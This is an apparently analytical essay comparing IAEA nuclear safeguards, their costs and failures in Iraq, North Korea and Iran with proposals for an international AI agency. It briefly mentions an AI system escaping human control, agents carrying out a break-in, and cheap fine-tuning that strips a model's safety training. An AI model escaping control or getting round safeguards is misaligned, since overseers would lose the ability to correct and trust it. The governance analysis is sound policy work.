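President Eisenhower tried again in December 1953 with his "Atoms for Peace" speech. By then the Soviet Union had the bomb too. Eisenhower proposed an agency to which both countries would hand over nuclear material for peaceful use. According to Fischer in *Looking back*, its chief purpose was to shrink both countries' stocks until neither could win a war with a surprise attack. By the time the agency was under way in 1957, none of the four main tasks Eisenhower had in mind for it, including this one, was likely to be carried out soon.

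Equal contributions would have favoured the side with more nuclear material. If one country has enough for 1,000 bombs and another has enough for 100, and each gives up enough for 50, the first loses 5% of its stock and the second loses half. The Soviet Union was sceptical, but it joined the negotiations because it wanted scientific contacts and political influence, and did not want the United States to dominate civilian nuclear power. It then sided with India and other developing countries that opposed safeguards.

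The agency's founding treaty, its Statute, gave it the job of spreading the peaceful benefits of atomic energy. The Statute, as quoted in International Information Programs' *International Atomic Energy Agency Fact Sheet*, also required the agency to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance did not serve any military purpose. This requirement covered only help that the agency gave, arranged or supervised, so a country could accept inspectors at one reactor and build another by itself without them.

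The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich puts this double mandate at the centre of *Inspectors for Peace*, a history of the IAEA. A review from the Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024) adds that the agency has no authority to punish violators. Promotion and control can conflict, but the consultants of 1946 also had good reasons for wanting to combine them. Their authority would have owned the dangerous plants, whereas the IAEA helped to spread nuclear technology to countries that would own it themselves.

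This retreat happened because the countries with bombs wanted to keep them, and many of the others wanted reactors with as few conditions as possible. Ignorance can't explain it, since both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs before they finished writing the Statute.

### The bargain of 1968

Britain, France and China had all tested bombs by 1964. The United States and the Soviet Union now both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. In return they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the countries with weapons would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The five countries that already had weapons could keep them and did not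 have to accept inspections.

| Design | Who runs dangerous plants | Who punishes violators | What happens to existing bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal report, 1946 | An international authority | Other states, after an early warning | Not settled |
| Baruch's plan, 1946 | An international authority | States acting together, with no veto | The United States gives them up once controls work |
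| Soviet plan, 1946 | States | National courts, and the Security Council with a veto | States destroy them within three months |
| IAEA and Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | States | The Security Council, with a veto | Five states keep them and promise to negotiate |

Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Someone who favours the cognitive explanation could reply that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had made nuclear war vivid to leaders on both sides. Both probably mattered. But if fear for humanity had been the main motive, the superpowers would surely have limited their own weapons first. Instead, they limited other countries' weapons and went on to build arsenals of tens of thousands of warheads.

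The treaty also gave the IAEA far more inspection work than its founders had planned. They had seen its safeguards as a stopgap until the great powers agreed to disarm. In the 1960s the United States began transferring to the agency the inspections required by its own deals with countries that bought its reactors, so a working inspection system existed when the treaty's negotiators needed one. The agency outgrew its original design without anyone having to find wiser designers, which counts against the strong version of the designers' limits argument. It grew when powerful states had a reason to let it, and only in ways that suited them.

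### What made nuclear control easier

*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that Hiroshima had made the danger of nuclear weapons plain to everyone, and that there is still no such consensus about AI. The bombing put radical plans for nuclear control on the agenda within months, but in 1946 it was not enough to get anyone to accept one.

Uranium also made control easier. Barnard and colleagues considered it indispensable for large-scale atomic energy, and remarked that control would be vastly harder if clay or iron could be used instead. But its scarcity made a monopoly tempting. Groves worked to buy up the world's supply, and claimed in December 1945 that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of uranium output. He thought the Soviet Union lacked good ore, so he saw less need for an agreement. A government could be similarly tempted to seek a monopoly on advanced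 AI chips, because a few companies dominate the market.

Only a few countries could export reactors and fuel in the 1950s and 1960s, so they could make inspection a condition of sale. Many governments expected cheap electricity from nuclear power and accepted inspectors to get it. Today, a government that wants the benefits of AI can download a capable model without accepting inspectors.

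## How does IAEA inspection work, and how well has it worked?

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA checks nuclear material through safeguards, a system of declarations, accounting, seals, cameras and inspections. In 2025 its inspectors made nearly 3,000 on-site checks in 191 states and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency also ran almost 1,400 cameras and bought more than 2,800 satellite images.

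### From a declaration to the Security Council

A state begins by declaring its nuclear material and describing the plants that handle it. It must tell the agency about a new plant as soon as it decides to build one, and inspectors later check that the building matches the design. Each plant also submits an itemised list giving the type, amount, form and location of its material (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*).

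Inspectors then take the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what is there. If a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 750 kg, it should have 250 kg. If the inspectors measure 247 kg, the missing 3 kg is "material unaccounted for". Somebody may have stolen it, or it may be stuck in the pipes. A 1% error in measuring the 800 kg would be 8 kg, about enough for a bomb, so accounting alone can't rule out theft at a large plant.

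Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again. Once an inspector has weighed a container, she closes it with a seal, and if the seal is intact on her next visit, she can assume that nobody has opened it. Cameras record what happens between visits. A broken seal or a locked door can count as an anomaly that the state must explain, even if no material is missing.

On a routine inspection, inspectors compare the operator's books with the material, usually by checking a random sample. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary gives two standard detection probabilities, 90% ("high") and 20% ("low"). If a store has 100 containers and a thief would have to empty five to get enough for a bomb, inspectors who open 37 at random have about a 90% chance of finding at least one empty container. For a 20% chance, they need to open only five. The agency also accepts a false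 alarm rate of up to 5% in its statistical tests. At that rate, an honest plant has a 64% chance of coming under suspicion at least once in twenty tests, so inspectors have to ask questions before they accuse anyone.

Environmental sampling can reveal work that the operator did not declare. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and a laboratory analyses the particles. If an operator says its plant enriches uranium only to 4%, it would have to explain any particles of 60% uranium found on the walls.

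If serious doubts remain, the agency can demand a special inspection, which may include places the state has not declared. It has done so against a state's wishes only once, in North Korea.

Analysts in Vienna combine the results with the state's own reports and with outside information such as news, trade data and tips from other governments. Krawec thinks the system works because a state has to keep its story consistent across all these sources. If the agency can't resolve a problem, its director general reports it to the 35-state Board of Governors. The board can find that a state is breaking its agreement and refer the case to the UN Security Council. Only the council can order sanctions or authorise force, and any permanent member can veto either.

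### Enough for one bomb

Inspectors judge how much missing material is too much using the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in the process. The timeliness goal sets how soon they should notice if that amount disappears. The agency can relax the time limits for states in which it has found no sign of hidden nuclear work. The figures below come from the 2001 and 2022 editions of the IAEA's glossary.

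| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to turn it into metal for a bomb | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not in used fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

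Iran's last verified stock, for example, included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each. About 42 kg of the enriched uranium would be enough for one significant quantity. Inspectors should verify such material every month, but they had not seen it since June 2025, so by mid-November 2026 they had missed about seventeen monthly checks.

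The monthly goal is not very strict. A state that had already tested the necessary equipment could remove uranium compounds the day after an inspection and convert them to metal before the next one, though it would still have to assemble the bomb.

George Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg for plutonium, half the agency's. If the agency adopted the American figure, it would have to inspect plutonium plants about twice as often. Moore considers the agency chronically underfunded and says this makes any change politically charged. The agency therefore keeps its figure partly for lack of money, although the figure looks purely technical.

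### What inspection costs

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) lists a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, of which €171.4 million goes to verification. That is less than half the computing cost of one of today's largest AI training runs. The secretariat had asked for enough to keep up with prices, but member states froze the budget at its 2025 level, even though the agency now safeguards more nuclear material than ever.

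Some members also pay late. In June 2026 the agency had only enough money to operate until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not paid that year's contributions, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The United States and China together supply about 45% of the budget, and both have increasingly paid late, as APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* reports. APLN puts the number of inspectors at about 800, a figure that probably includes analysts and support staff.

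### Iraq and the buildings nobody declared

Iraq belonged to the treaty, and for years inspectors found its declared material in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country. They uncovered a secret weapons programme that employed thousands of people and had tried several ways of enriching uranium. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, a site the agency's inspectors already visited regularly, but they had seen only the buildings Iraq declared.

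After it invaded Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to take highly enriched fuel from its inspected reactors and make a bomb before inspectors could stop it. The war ended that effort too.

The inspectors had followed their rules, which reflected what states had wanted. When governments negotiated the standard safeguards agreement around 1970, industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan wanted to protect their companies' secrets. They accepted checks at agreed points in declared plants. This left the agency with little practical ability to look for hidden plants.

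In 1993 the agency began a reform programme called 93+2. Some of the new measures, such as environmental sampling at places inspectors could already enter, needed no new legal powers. Others did, so in 1997 the board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must report more of its nuclear activities, including some research and equipment manufacturing, and let inspectors into more places at short notice.

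States can decline to sign the protocol, and many have. At the end of 2024, it was in force in 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA. For 75 of those states, the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For another 61, it could draw that conclusion only about the material they had declared.

### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors start work until 1992. It told them that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times. The agency caught the false declaration within months, using methods it had begun to develop only after its experience in Iraq.

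In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites where it suspected North Korea was hiding nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which any member may do with three months' notice. The IAEA's board referred the case to the UN Security Council, where China had a veto, and the council only urged North Korea to cooperate.

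A 1994 deal with the United States then froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years under the agency's monitoring. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of that year, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Finding the violation had made the freeze possible, but once North Korea was willing to bear the consequences of leaving, inspectors could not stop it.

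### Iran after the bombs

In 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret enrichment work. The agency investigated, and its board referred Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Wasil credits those sanctions with bringing about the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran cut back its programme and accepted extensive inspections. The United States left the deal in 2018 and brought back its own sanctions. Iran later enriched uranium well beyond the deal's limits.

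In early June 2025, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board about undeclared nuclear material and activities at three Iranian sites. He said the agency "cannot ignore the stockpiling of over 400 kg" of highly enriched uranium, according to the IAEA. On 12 June the board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel started bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating.

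Inspectors lost track of the uranium as soon as the strikes began. They had been due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that day, and in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. In September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections (IAEA, 2026). Over the following months, Iran let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once but none of the bombed ones, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable" under the threat of attack.

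The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The agency stopped all inspections in Iran that month and resumed them in June with a visit to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, according to Grossi's statement to the board (IAEA, 2026). Later in June, the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Grossi expected his inspectors to return to the enrichment sites, but Tehran said they could come only after a final deal, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

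Inspectors had still not returned by 19 November, when the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that Bushehr was the only place inspectors had visited in the previous quarter. The four governments said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out. Earlier that month, Iran had told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while the US president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked for assurances that nobody would misuse what inspectors learned.

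During the June 2025 strikes on Iran, Miles Brundage noted in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that the bombing was happening even though almost nobody doubted the IAEA's main findings. Brundage, who favours a similar agency for AI, thinks the 2015 nuclear deal might have prevented the crisis had it survived. He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors can measure uranium much more easily than they can establish what a government intends, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon.

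Other governments may draw the unfortunate lesson that building a bomb protects a country better than admitting inspectors. Iran let inspectors in for years and two nuclear-armed states bombed it, while North Korea threw them out, built a bomb and has not been attacked since. Iran's long record of concealment makes the comparison somewhat unfair, but a government deciding whether to admit inspectors may care more about the outcomes.

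### Chemical weapons in Syria and Russia

Wasil looks for the same weakness in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has stronger formal inspection powers. Its members can request a "challenge inspection" of another member at about twelve hours' notice.

In 2021 the OPCW found that Syria had broken the chemical weapons treaty and suspended some of its rights as a member. Russia, Syria's ally, blocked anything tougher in the Security Council. The organisation had achieved more in 2013 and 2014, when Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. The United States was then threatening to attack, and Russia supported the disarmament plan.

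Strong inspection powers are of little use if no member wants to invoke them against a great power. In 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Wasil wrote that November that the United States had imposed sanctions, but that the OPCW had not officially investigated the alleged violations. Russia had lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council but remained a member of the organisation.

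### Did the treaty slow the spread of the bomb?

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Five of them had the bomb before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed and joined as recognised nuclear powers, while India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea is the only country that has joined without the bomb and then built one. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before it joined in 1991.

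This record does not prove that the treaty works, because countries that don't want a bomb have little reason to stay out. Imagine 100 countries, 20 of which want a bomb. The other 80 all join the treaty, and so do eight of the 20, hoping to cheat. About 9% of members then pursue a bomb, compared with 100% of non-members, even though the treaty has not changed any country's plans.

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) tries to deal with this problem by adjusting for differences between the states that joined the treaty and those that did not, including signs of how willing each was to commit itself. After the adjustment, members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than the raw count, and more encouraging than Poirier and Hoffman's finding that security treaties as a group had no measurable effect. But a statistical adjustment can't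 capture a leader's private intentions, and so few countries have sought a bomb that a handful of cases can change the result. The study also covers treaty membership as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of inspections from that of export controls or the stigma of breaking a promise.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries receiving IAEA technical aid with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making and reprocessing fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. Selection could explain this as well, since a government that is thinking about a bomb has a good reason to ask for this kind of help. The two studies are still compatible, because the treaty may discourage most members from seeking a bomb while the aid that attracts them makes building one easier for a few.

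### Is the IAEA a failed model?

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" can point out that the agency missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, could not stop North Korea from building a bomb, and has lost track of enough uranium in Iran for ten bombs. Defenders can reply that its job was to make cheating slower and riskier, and that almost all countries still do not have nuclear weapons.

Both sides tend to give the agency too much credit or blame for what governments did. American security guarantees persuaded some allies that they did not need their own nuclear weapons. Bombing did at least as much as inspection to stop Iraq's nuclear program. In North Korea and Iran, the agency supplied good information to governments that could not agree on what to do with it. The agency's technical record since 1991 is fairly strong, at least where inspectors have had access. The response to violations has been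 much weaker, mainly because of the Security Council veto and the interests of the great powers, which better inspection would not change.

Even the failure rate in the defenders' best statistic would be too high for some AI risks. Of about 190 treaty members, only North Korea joined without nuclear weapons and then built them. If twenty AI developers could each cause a catastrophe, and each had the same 1-in-190 chance of evading control, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 10%. A determined cheat probably has a better chance than 1 in 190, because most of those countries never tried to build a weapon. The world has lived with a nuclear-armed North Korea for twenty years partly because other countries can deter it, but nobody knows how to deter an AI system that has escaped human control.

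### Learning from failure

The Additional Protocol is good evidence against the strong version of the argument from designers' limits. The officials of the 1990s were not inherently wiser than those of 1970, yet they found a serious defect in the rules and fixed much of it.

But states took six years after the discoveries in Iraq to agree on the protocol, and 27 years later, a quarter of the countries with comprehensive agreements still did not have it in force. In six years, the largest AI training runs would become more than 15,000 times bigger if they kept growing fivefold a year.

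The world was also lucky in Iraq, because a war fought for other reasons exposed the nuclear programme before it had produced a bomb. An AI agency might get less warning. Brundage notes that the 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon, which would have left time to negotiate. In AI, a small but critical change, such as switching off a safety feature, might take only minutes. He adds that the most dangerous activities may take months, but nobody yet knows how long they would take.

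AI has the advantage of producing many smaller failures to learn from. The break-in by OpenAI's agents exposed serious weaknesses without killing anyone. An agency's ability to act on such a lesson would depend on who has to approve the changes. The IAEA could use its existing powers to introduce environmental sampling at sites it already inspected. For wider access, it needed each state's consent to the Additional Protocol, which Iran signed in 2003 but has never ratified.

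## What would an international AI agency do under the main proposals?

*Governance of superintelligence*, published in 2023 by Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI, called for "something like an IAEA" but described a body with powers that the IAEA lacks. This international authority would inspect any AI effort above a certain threshold, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how the effort deployed its systems. The IAEA can report that plutonium is missing from a reactor, but it cannot order the state to shut the reactor down.

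Others have since used the comparison for both much weaker and much stronger bodies. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts the proposals into seven models, including panels that build scientific consensus and organisations that enforce restrictions. So two ministers who both support an "IAEA for AI" may disagree about nearly everything it would do.

### A forum that sets standards

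By July 2026 Altman was proposing something milder, "a US-led international forum that establishes accepted standards". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, quotes this from Altman's article in the *Financial Times*. The forum would provide expert analysis of what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, and countries and companies that followed its rules would get access to the technology.

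The promise of access, and the threat of losing it, would give the forum leverage over countries that cannot build frontier AI themselves, but not over the United States, which would lead the forum and already has the technology. The companies would also be in an odd position, because they would take part in a body whose rules decide who may have their products. The passage Lehane quotes does not specify who would check that members were telling the truth.

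Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, objected that Altman left out the United Nations, where every country has a seat. Both served on the UN's advisory body on AI. They want an International AI Agency that would gather evidence, support common standards for safety tests and incident reports, help governments build up their regulators and give countries a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. They would start with willing countries, such as Britain, France, India and Singapore, because they argue that waiting for everyone would paralyse the effort and they do not want the United States and China to be able to block it.

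That makes agreement much easier, but without the United States and China, the agency would have very few frontier data centres to inspect. Its members could make safety tests a condition of selling AI in their markets, though Chesterman and Hall do not mention this. They also name no penalty for a country or company that ignores the standards.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested an expert body to establish a scientific position on AI's risks, and a separate organisation to set standards and help countries apply them. The UN set up its scientific panel in 2025, but the standards organisation has not been created.

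China proposed its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, treats the lack of a dedicated AI institution as the central problem and points to the IAEA as a precedent. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed that summer's AI summits, including China's World AI Conference, and saw a widening divide between the United States and China. If each country leads its own forum, other governments could join the one with the weaker standards.

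### Certifying countries or inspecting companies

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation in 2023. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the organisation would certify that a country regulated AI properly and leave the country to supervise its own firms. One of its models is the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses whether countries have adequate laws and regulators against money laundering but leaves them to police their own banks.

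A certifier can be small, and governments might accept it readily because no foreign inspector would have to enter a data centre. But it would depend on national regulators, and a regulator captured by companies or a government hiding its own project could mislead it. Belfield also notes that the organisations Trager's group used as models are not backed by an equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

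Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes four linked institutions that would fill some of these gaps. The proposal begins with national rules, under which a company planning a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP would tell its government in advance and, later on, submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe. Regulators might eventually be able to refuse permission for a run. They would also audit large data centres and have independent testers examine models before release.

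An International AI Agency would then align the national rules, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI. It would aim both to promote frontier development and to make it safe, a double mandate like the IAEA's. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, a country could not import advanced chips unless the agency had certified its rules. The fourth institution is a project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together.

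Enforcement of this scheme depends on controlling the supply of chips. Belfield points out that each item under the main nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A few governments could therefore fairly easily cut off a violator that relied on imports. They could do little to the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and any violator could keep using the chips already in its data centres.

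The agency would grow slowly. It could begin by checking whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, then monitor data centres remotely and eventually send auditors. Belfield compares this to the IAEA, whose first safeguards covered only research and small power reactors. He answers the objection that governments disagree about the danger by arguing that testing frontier models will supply the missing evidence. Testing may supply it, but the reactions to the Hugging Face break-in showed that evidence does not always settle an argument.

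Proposals that build on national rules are also vulnerable to changes in those rules. Belfield's proposal relied partly on an American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, four months after the paper appeared.

The scheme has more trouble with the last of the four tasks, adapting as the technology changes. Belfield expects the threshold to rise so that it covers only the few largest training runs. Suppose it rises fivefold in a year, in step with those runs, while better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three. Anybody with a fifteenth of the computing set by the new threshold could then match a model that was on the threshold last year, without telling the agency. This is fine if only the newest systems are dangerous, but if some danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological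 weapon, the threshold ought to fall every year.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes how a model's safety training can be undone with too little computing power to reach any threshold for large training runs. Researchers did this with as few as ten specially designed examples, for less than 20 cents. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, also argues that restricting downloadable models drives people towards unsupervised ones unless they have a supervised alternative. Poorer countries have the most to lose from such restrictions, because few of them can train their own models.

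Gomes proposes building the checks into the chips, which would keep signed records of large training runs. An agency would look more closely if the records didn't match what the operator had declared, or if someone reported a violation. After a first breach, the operator would have to fix the problem and accept closer monitoring. If the breaches continued, it would lose its certification, and the agency would refer the worst cases to an enforcement body. Graduated penalties let an agency deal with a small violation without starting a diplomatic crisis. But Gomes accepts that the heaviest penalties, such as export controls, would depend on states acting together, so the agency could be as helpless against a great power as the IAEA is.

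Gomes also summarises Mark Robinson's plan for the UN to convene an International AI Agency. The United States and China would begin negotiating immediately and set up a first version by 2028, as part of a "Grand Bargain" on AI. Robinson used to lead the international agreements team at ITER, a nuclear fusion project in France. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile, *Mark Robinson*, he negotiated 74 arrangements there, worth about $7 billion, with seven members that include the United States, China and Russia.

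ITER shows that rivals can run an expensive project together, though none of them had to give up a lead to join. But the idea came out of talks between Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985, and the members didn't sign their agreement until 2006. The IAEA opened less than four years after Eisenhower proposed it in a speech, but it had few powers at first. An AI agency could perhaps formally exist by 2028, but it would still need a way to respond if one of the two countries that made the bargain broke it.

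### A ban with inspectors

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to stop the most dangerous AI work altogether. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Under their proposed agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban some research, but people could still use today's safe applications.

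A fuller legal text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders. The draft presents its numbers as guesses by people who are not policymakers, but it is by far the most specific proposal. Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without telling the agency. A developer planning to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report the run beforehand, hand over the training code and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the developer could go ahead, though the agency could extend the deadline or order a pause later. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than a hundredth of the size of today's largest runs, and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP.

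The draft would also give owners 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to a site that the agency monitors. The H100 is an NVIDIA chip for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to stay outside the monitored sites could not easily complete a banned training run.

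An executive council of 15 members would decide most questions. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat but no veto, and most decisions, including whether to order a surprise inspection, would need a simple majority. The ten elected members could therefore send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre even if all five permanent members objected. The veto has often protected violators of nuclear and chemical treaties, but removing it would give the countries whose consent matters most a strong reason not to sign.

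MIRI's proposed treaty addresses adaptation more carefully than most proposals do. In an emergency, the director-general could tighten the limits at once, and the change would last 30 days unless the council approved it. Speed would matter because, if methods kept improving threefold a year, developers could match today's best models with 10²⁴ FLOP in about four years. That is one reason the treaty would restrict research as well as computing. The treaty would do little about misuse of existing models, since removing a model's safeguards takes far less than 10²² FLOP and nobody would have to report it.

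Non-member countries would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. Members would promise to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable measures to stop non-members from developing superintelligence. The draft also refers to "Protective Actions". Its commentary compares creating a single superintelligence to "a mass thermonuclear exchange", and a government that takes this comparison seriously might well use force.

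MIRI has some answer to detection, response and adaptation, at least on paper, but its proposal is weaker on getting governments to agree. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that all governments should in principle be able to accept a prohibition, because none has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control. This argument depends on governments believing that nobody could control superintelligence, and a government that thinks its own engineers could do so would see the ban as giving up a decisive advantage. The disagreement over the treaty is therefore largely about how hard AI is to control, which diplomats cannot resolve by bargaining.

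*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes three other draft treaties. One is from the campaign group PauseAI, one is by Tolga Bilge, and one is by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who would have the UN prohibit dangerous AI and create an organisation for monitoring, enforcement and research. Mary Robinson, the former Irish president, has also long wanted rules with legal force. After the Seoul AI summit of 2024 she called for "binding, globally agreed regulations", according to The Elders, the group of former leaders she then chaired, and said that voluntary deals between companies and a few states were not enough. Her co-author in September 2026, Ahmet Üzümcü, had run the OPCW while Syria was giving up its declared chemical weapons.

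### A slowdown that everyone can watch

AI 2040's *Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, takes almost the opposite approach to research. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, whose earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended badly for humanity. In *Plan A*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. They then develop more capable AI slowly, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040.

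MIRI would restrict dangerous research, while the AI Futures Project would publish everything. Publishing would let each country see what the others are doing, and companies would gain less by rushing if they couldn't keep their discoveries secret. But it would also give the best methods to anyone running a secret project. Control over computing power would then matter even more, because computing power would be the main thing such a project still lacked.

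The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", a term adapted from the Cold War's mutually assured destruction, with data centres rather than cities as the targets. A great power could impose this penalty on another without anyone's vote, which is a great advantage over most other penalties in these proposals. But it could also start a war, especially if one side wrongly believed the other was cheating.

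Plan A is a recommendation, and its authors do not expect governments to follow it. They wrote it as a story because they think most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail a world where they succeed. In the story, the deal comes in the middle of 2029, though the authors would like one much sooner. They think companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. If every date in that range were equally likely, the chance of it arriving before the deal would be about one in five.

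### How much one phrase covers

The table sets these designs side by side. The last column gives the task that each leaves most open.

| What "IAEA for AI" can mean | Who belongs | What the rules cover | What members gain | What violators lose | Task left most open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards forum (Altman, 2026) | Countries and companies, led by the US | Standards for advanced AI | Access to the technology | Access | Detect |
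| Standards agency (Chesterman and Hall) | Willing states first | Testing, monitoring and incident reports | Shared evidence and help with regulation | Nothing specified | Respond |
| Certifier of countries (Trager and colleagues, 2023) | States | National AI regulation | A certificate | The certificate | Detect |
| Inspectorate (Belfield) | States with AI rules of their own | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP | Advanced chips and shared benefits | Chip imports | Adapt |
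| Licensing body (OpenAI, 2023) | Not specified | Any effort above a threshold | Not specified | Freedom to deploy | Agree |
| Ban (If Anyone Builds It) | All willing states | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, with reports from 10²² | Supervised use of AI and chips | Chips, and perhaps more | Agree |
| Joint slowdown (AI 2040) | The US and China, then others | All AI research | A chance to catch up safely | Perhaps their data centres | Agree |

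Proposals lower in the table are harder to agree on because they require bigger changes. Members of a forum have to do little, but a ban would require companies to abandon their main business. Downs and colleagues' work on the depth of agreements would predict this pattern.

Perhaps an agency could start with limited powers and gain more over time, as Belfield hopes and much as the IAEA did. MIRI's writers advise against small first steps because they think the situation is already out of hand and doubt that it will become much clearer before it is too late. If they are right about the time available, Belfield's path, which he says could take years or decades, would produce a good agency too late to prevent a catastrophe. If they are wrong, insisting on a ban could leave the world without the modest agency it might have had. But a modest agency need not rule out a later ban, so long as governments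 don't mistake the agency for a solution.

### What the companies have asked for

OpenAI's leaders have been asking for some kind of international control of AI since 2023, though the form they propose keeps changing. In a post that year, they suggested that the world might agree to limit how much frontier AI could improve each year. They did not want to stop it, and according to The Decoder, they thought stopping superintelligence would take something like a "global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work.

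On 13 May 2026, hours before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, Lehane said that OpenAI would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026).

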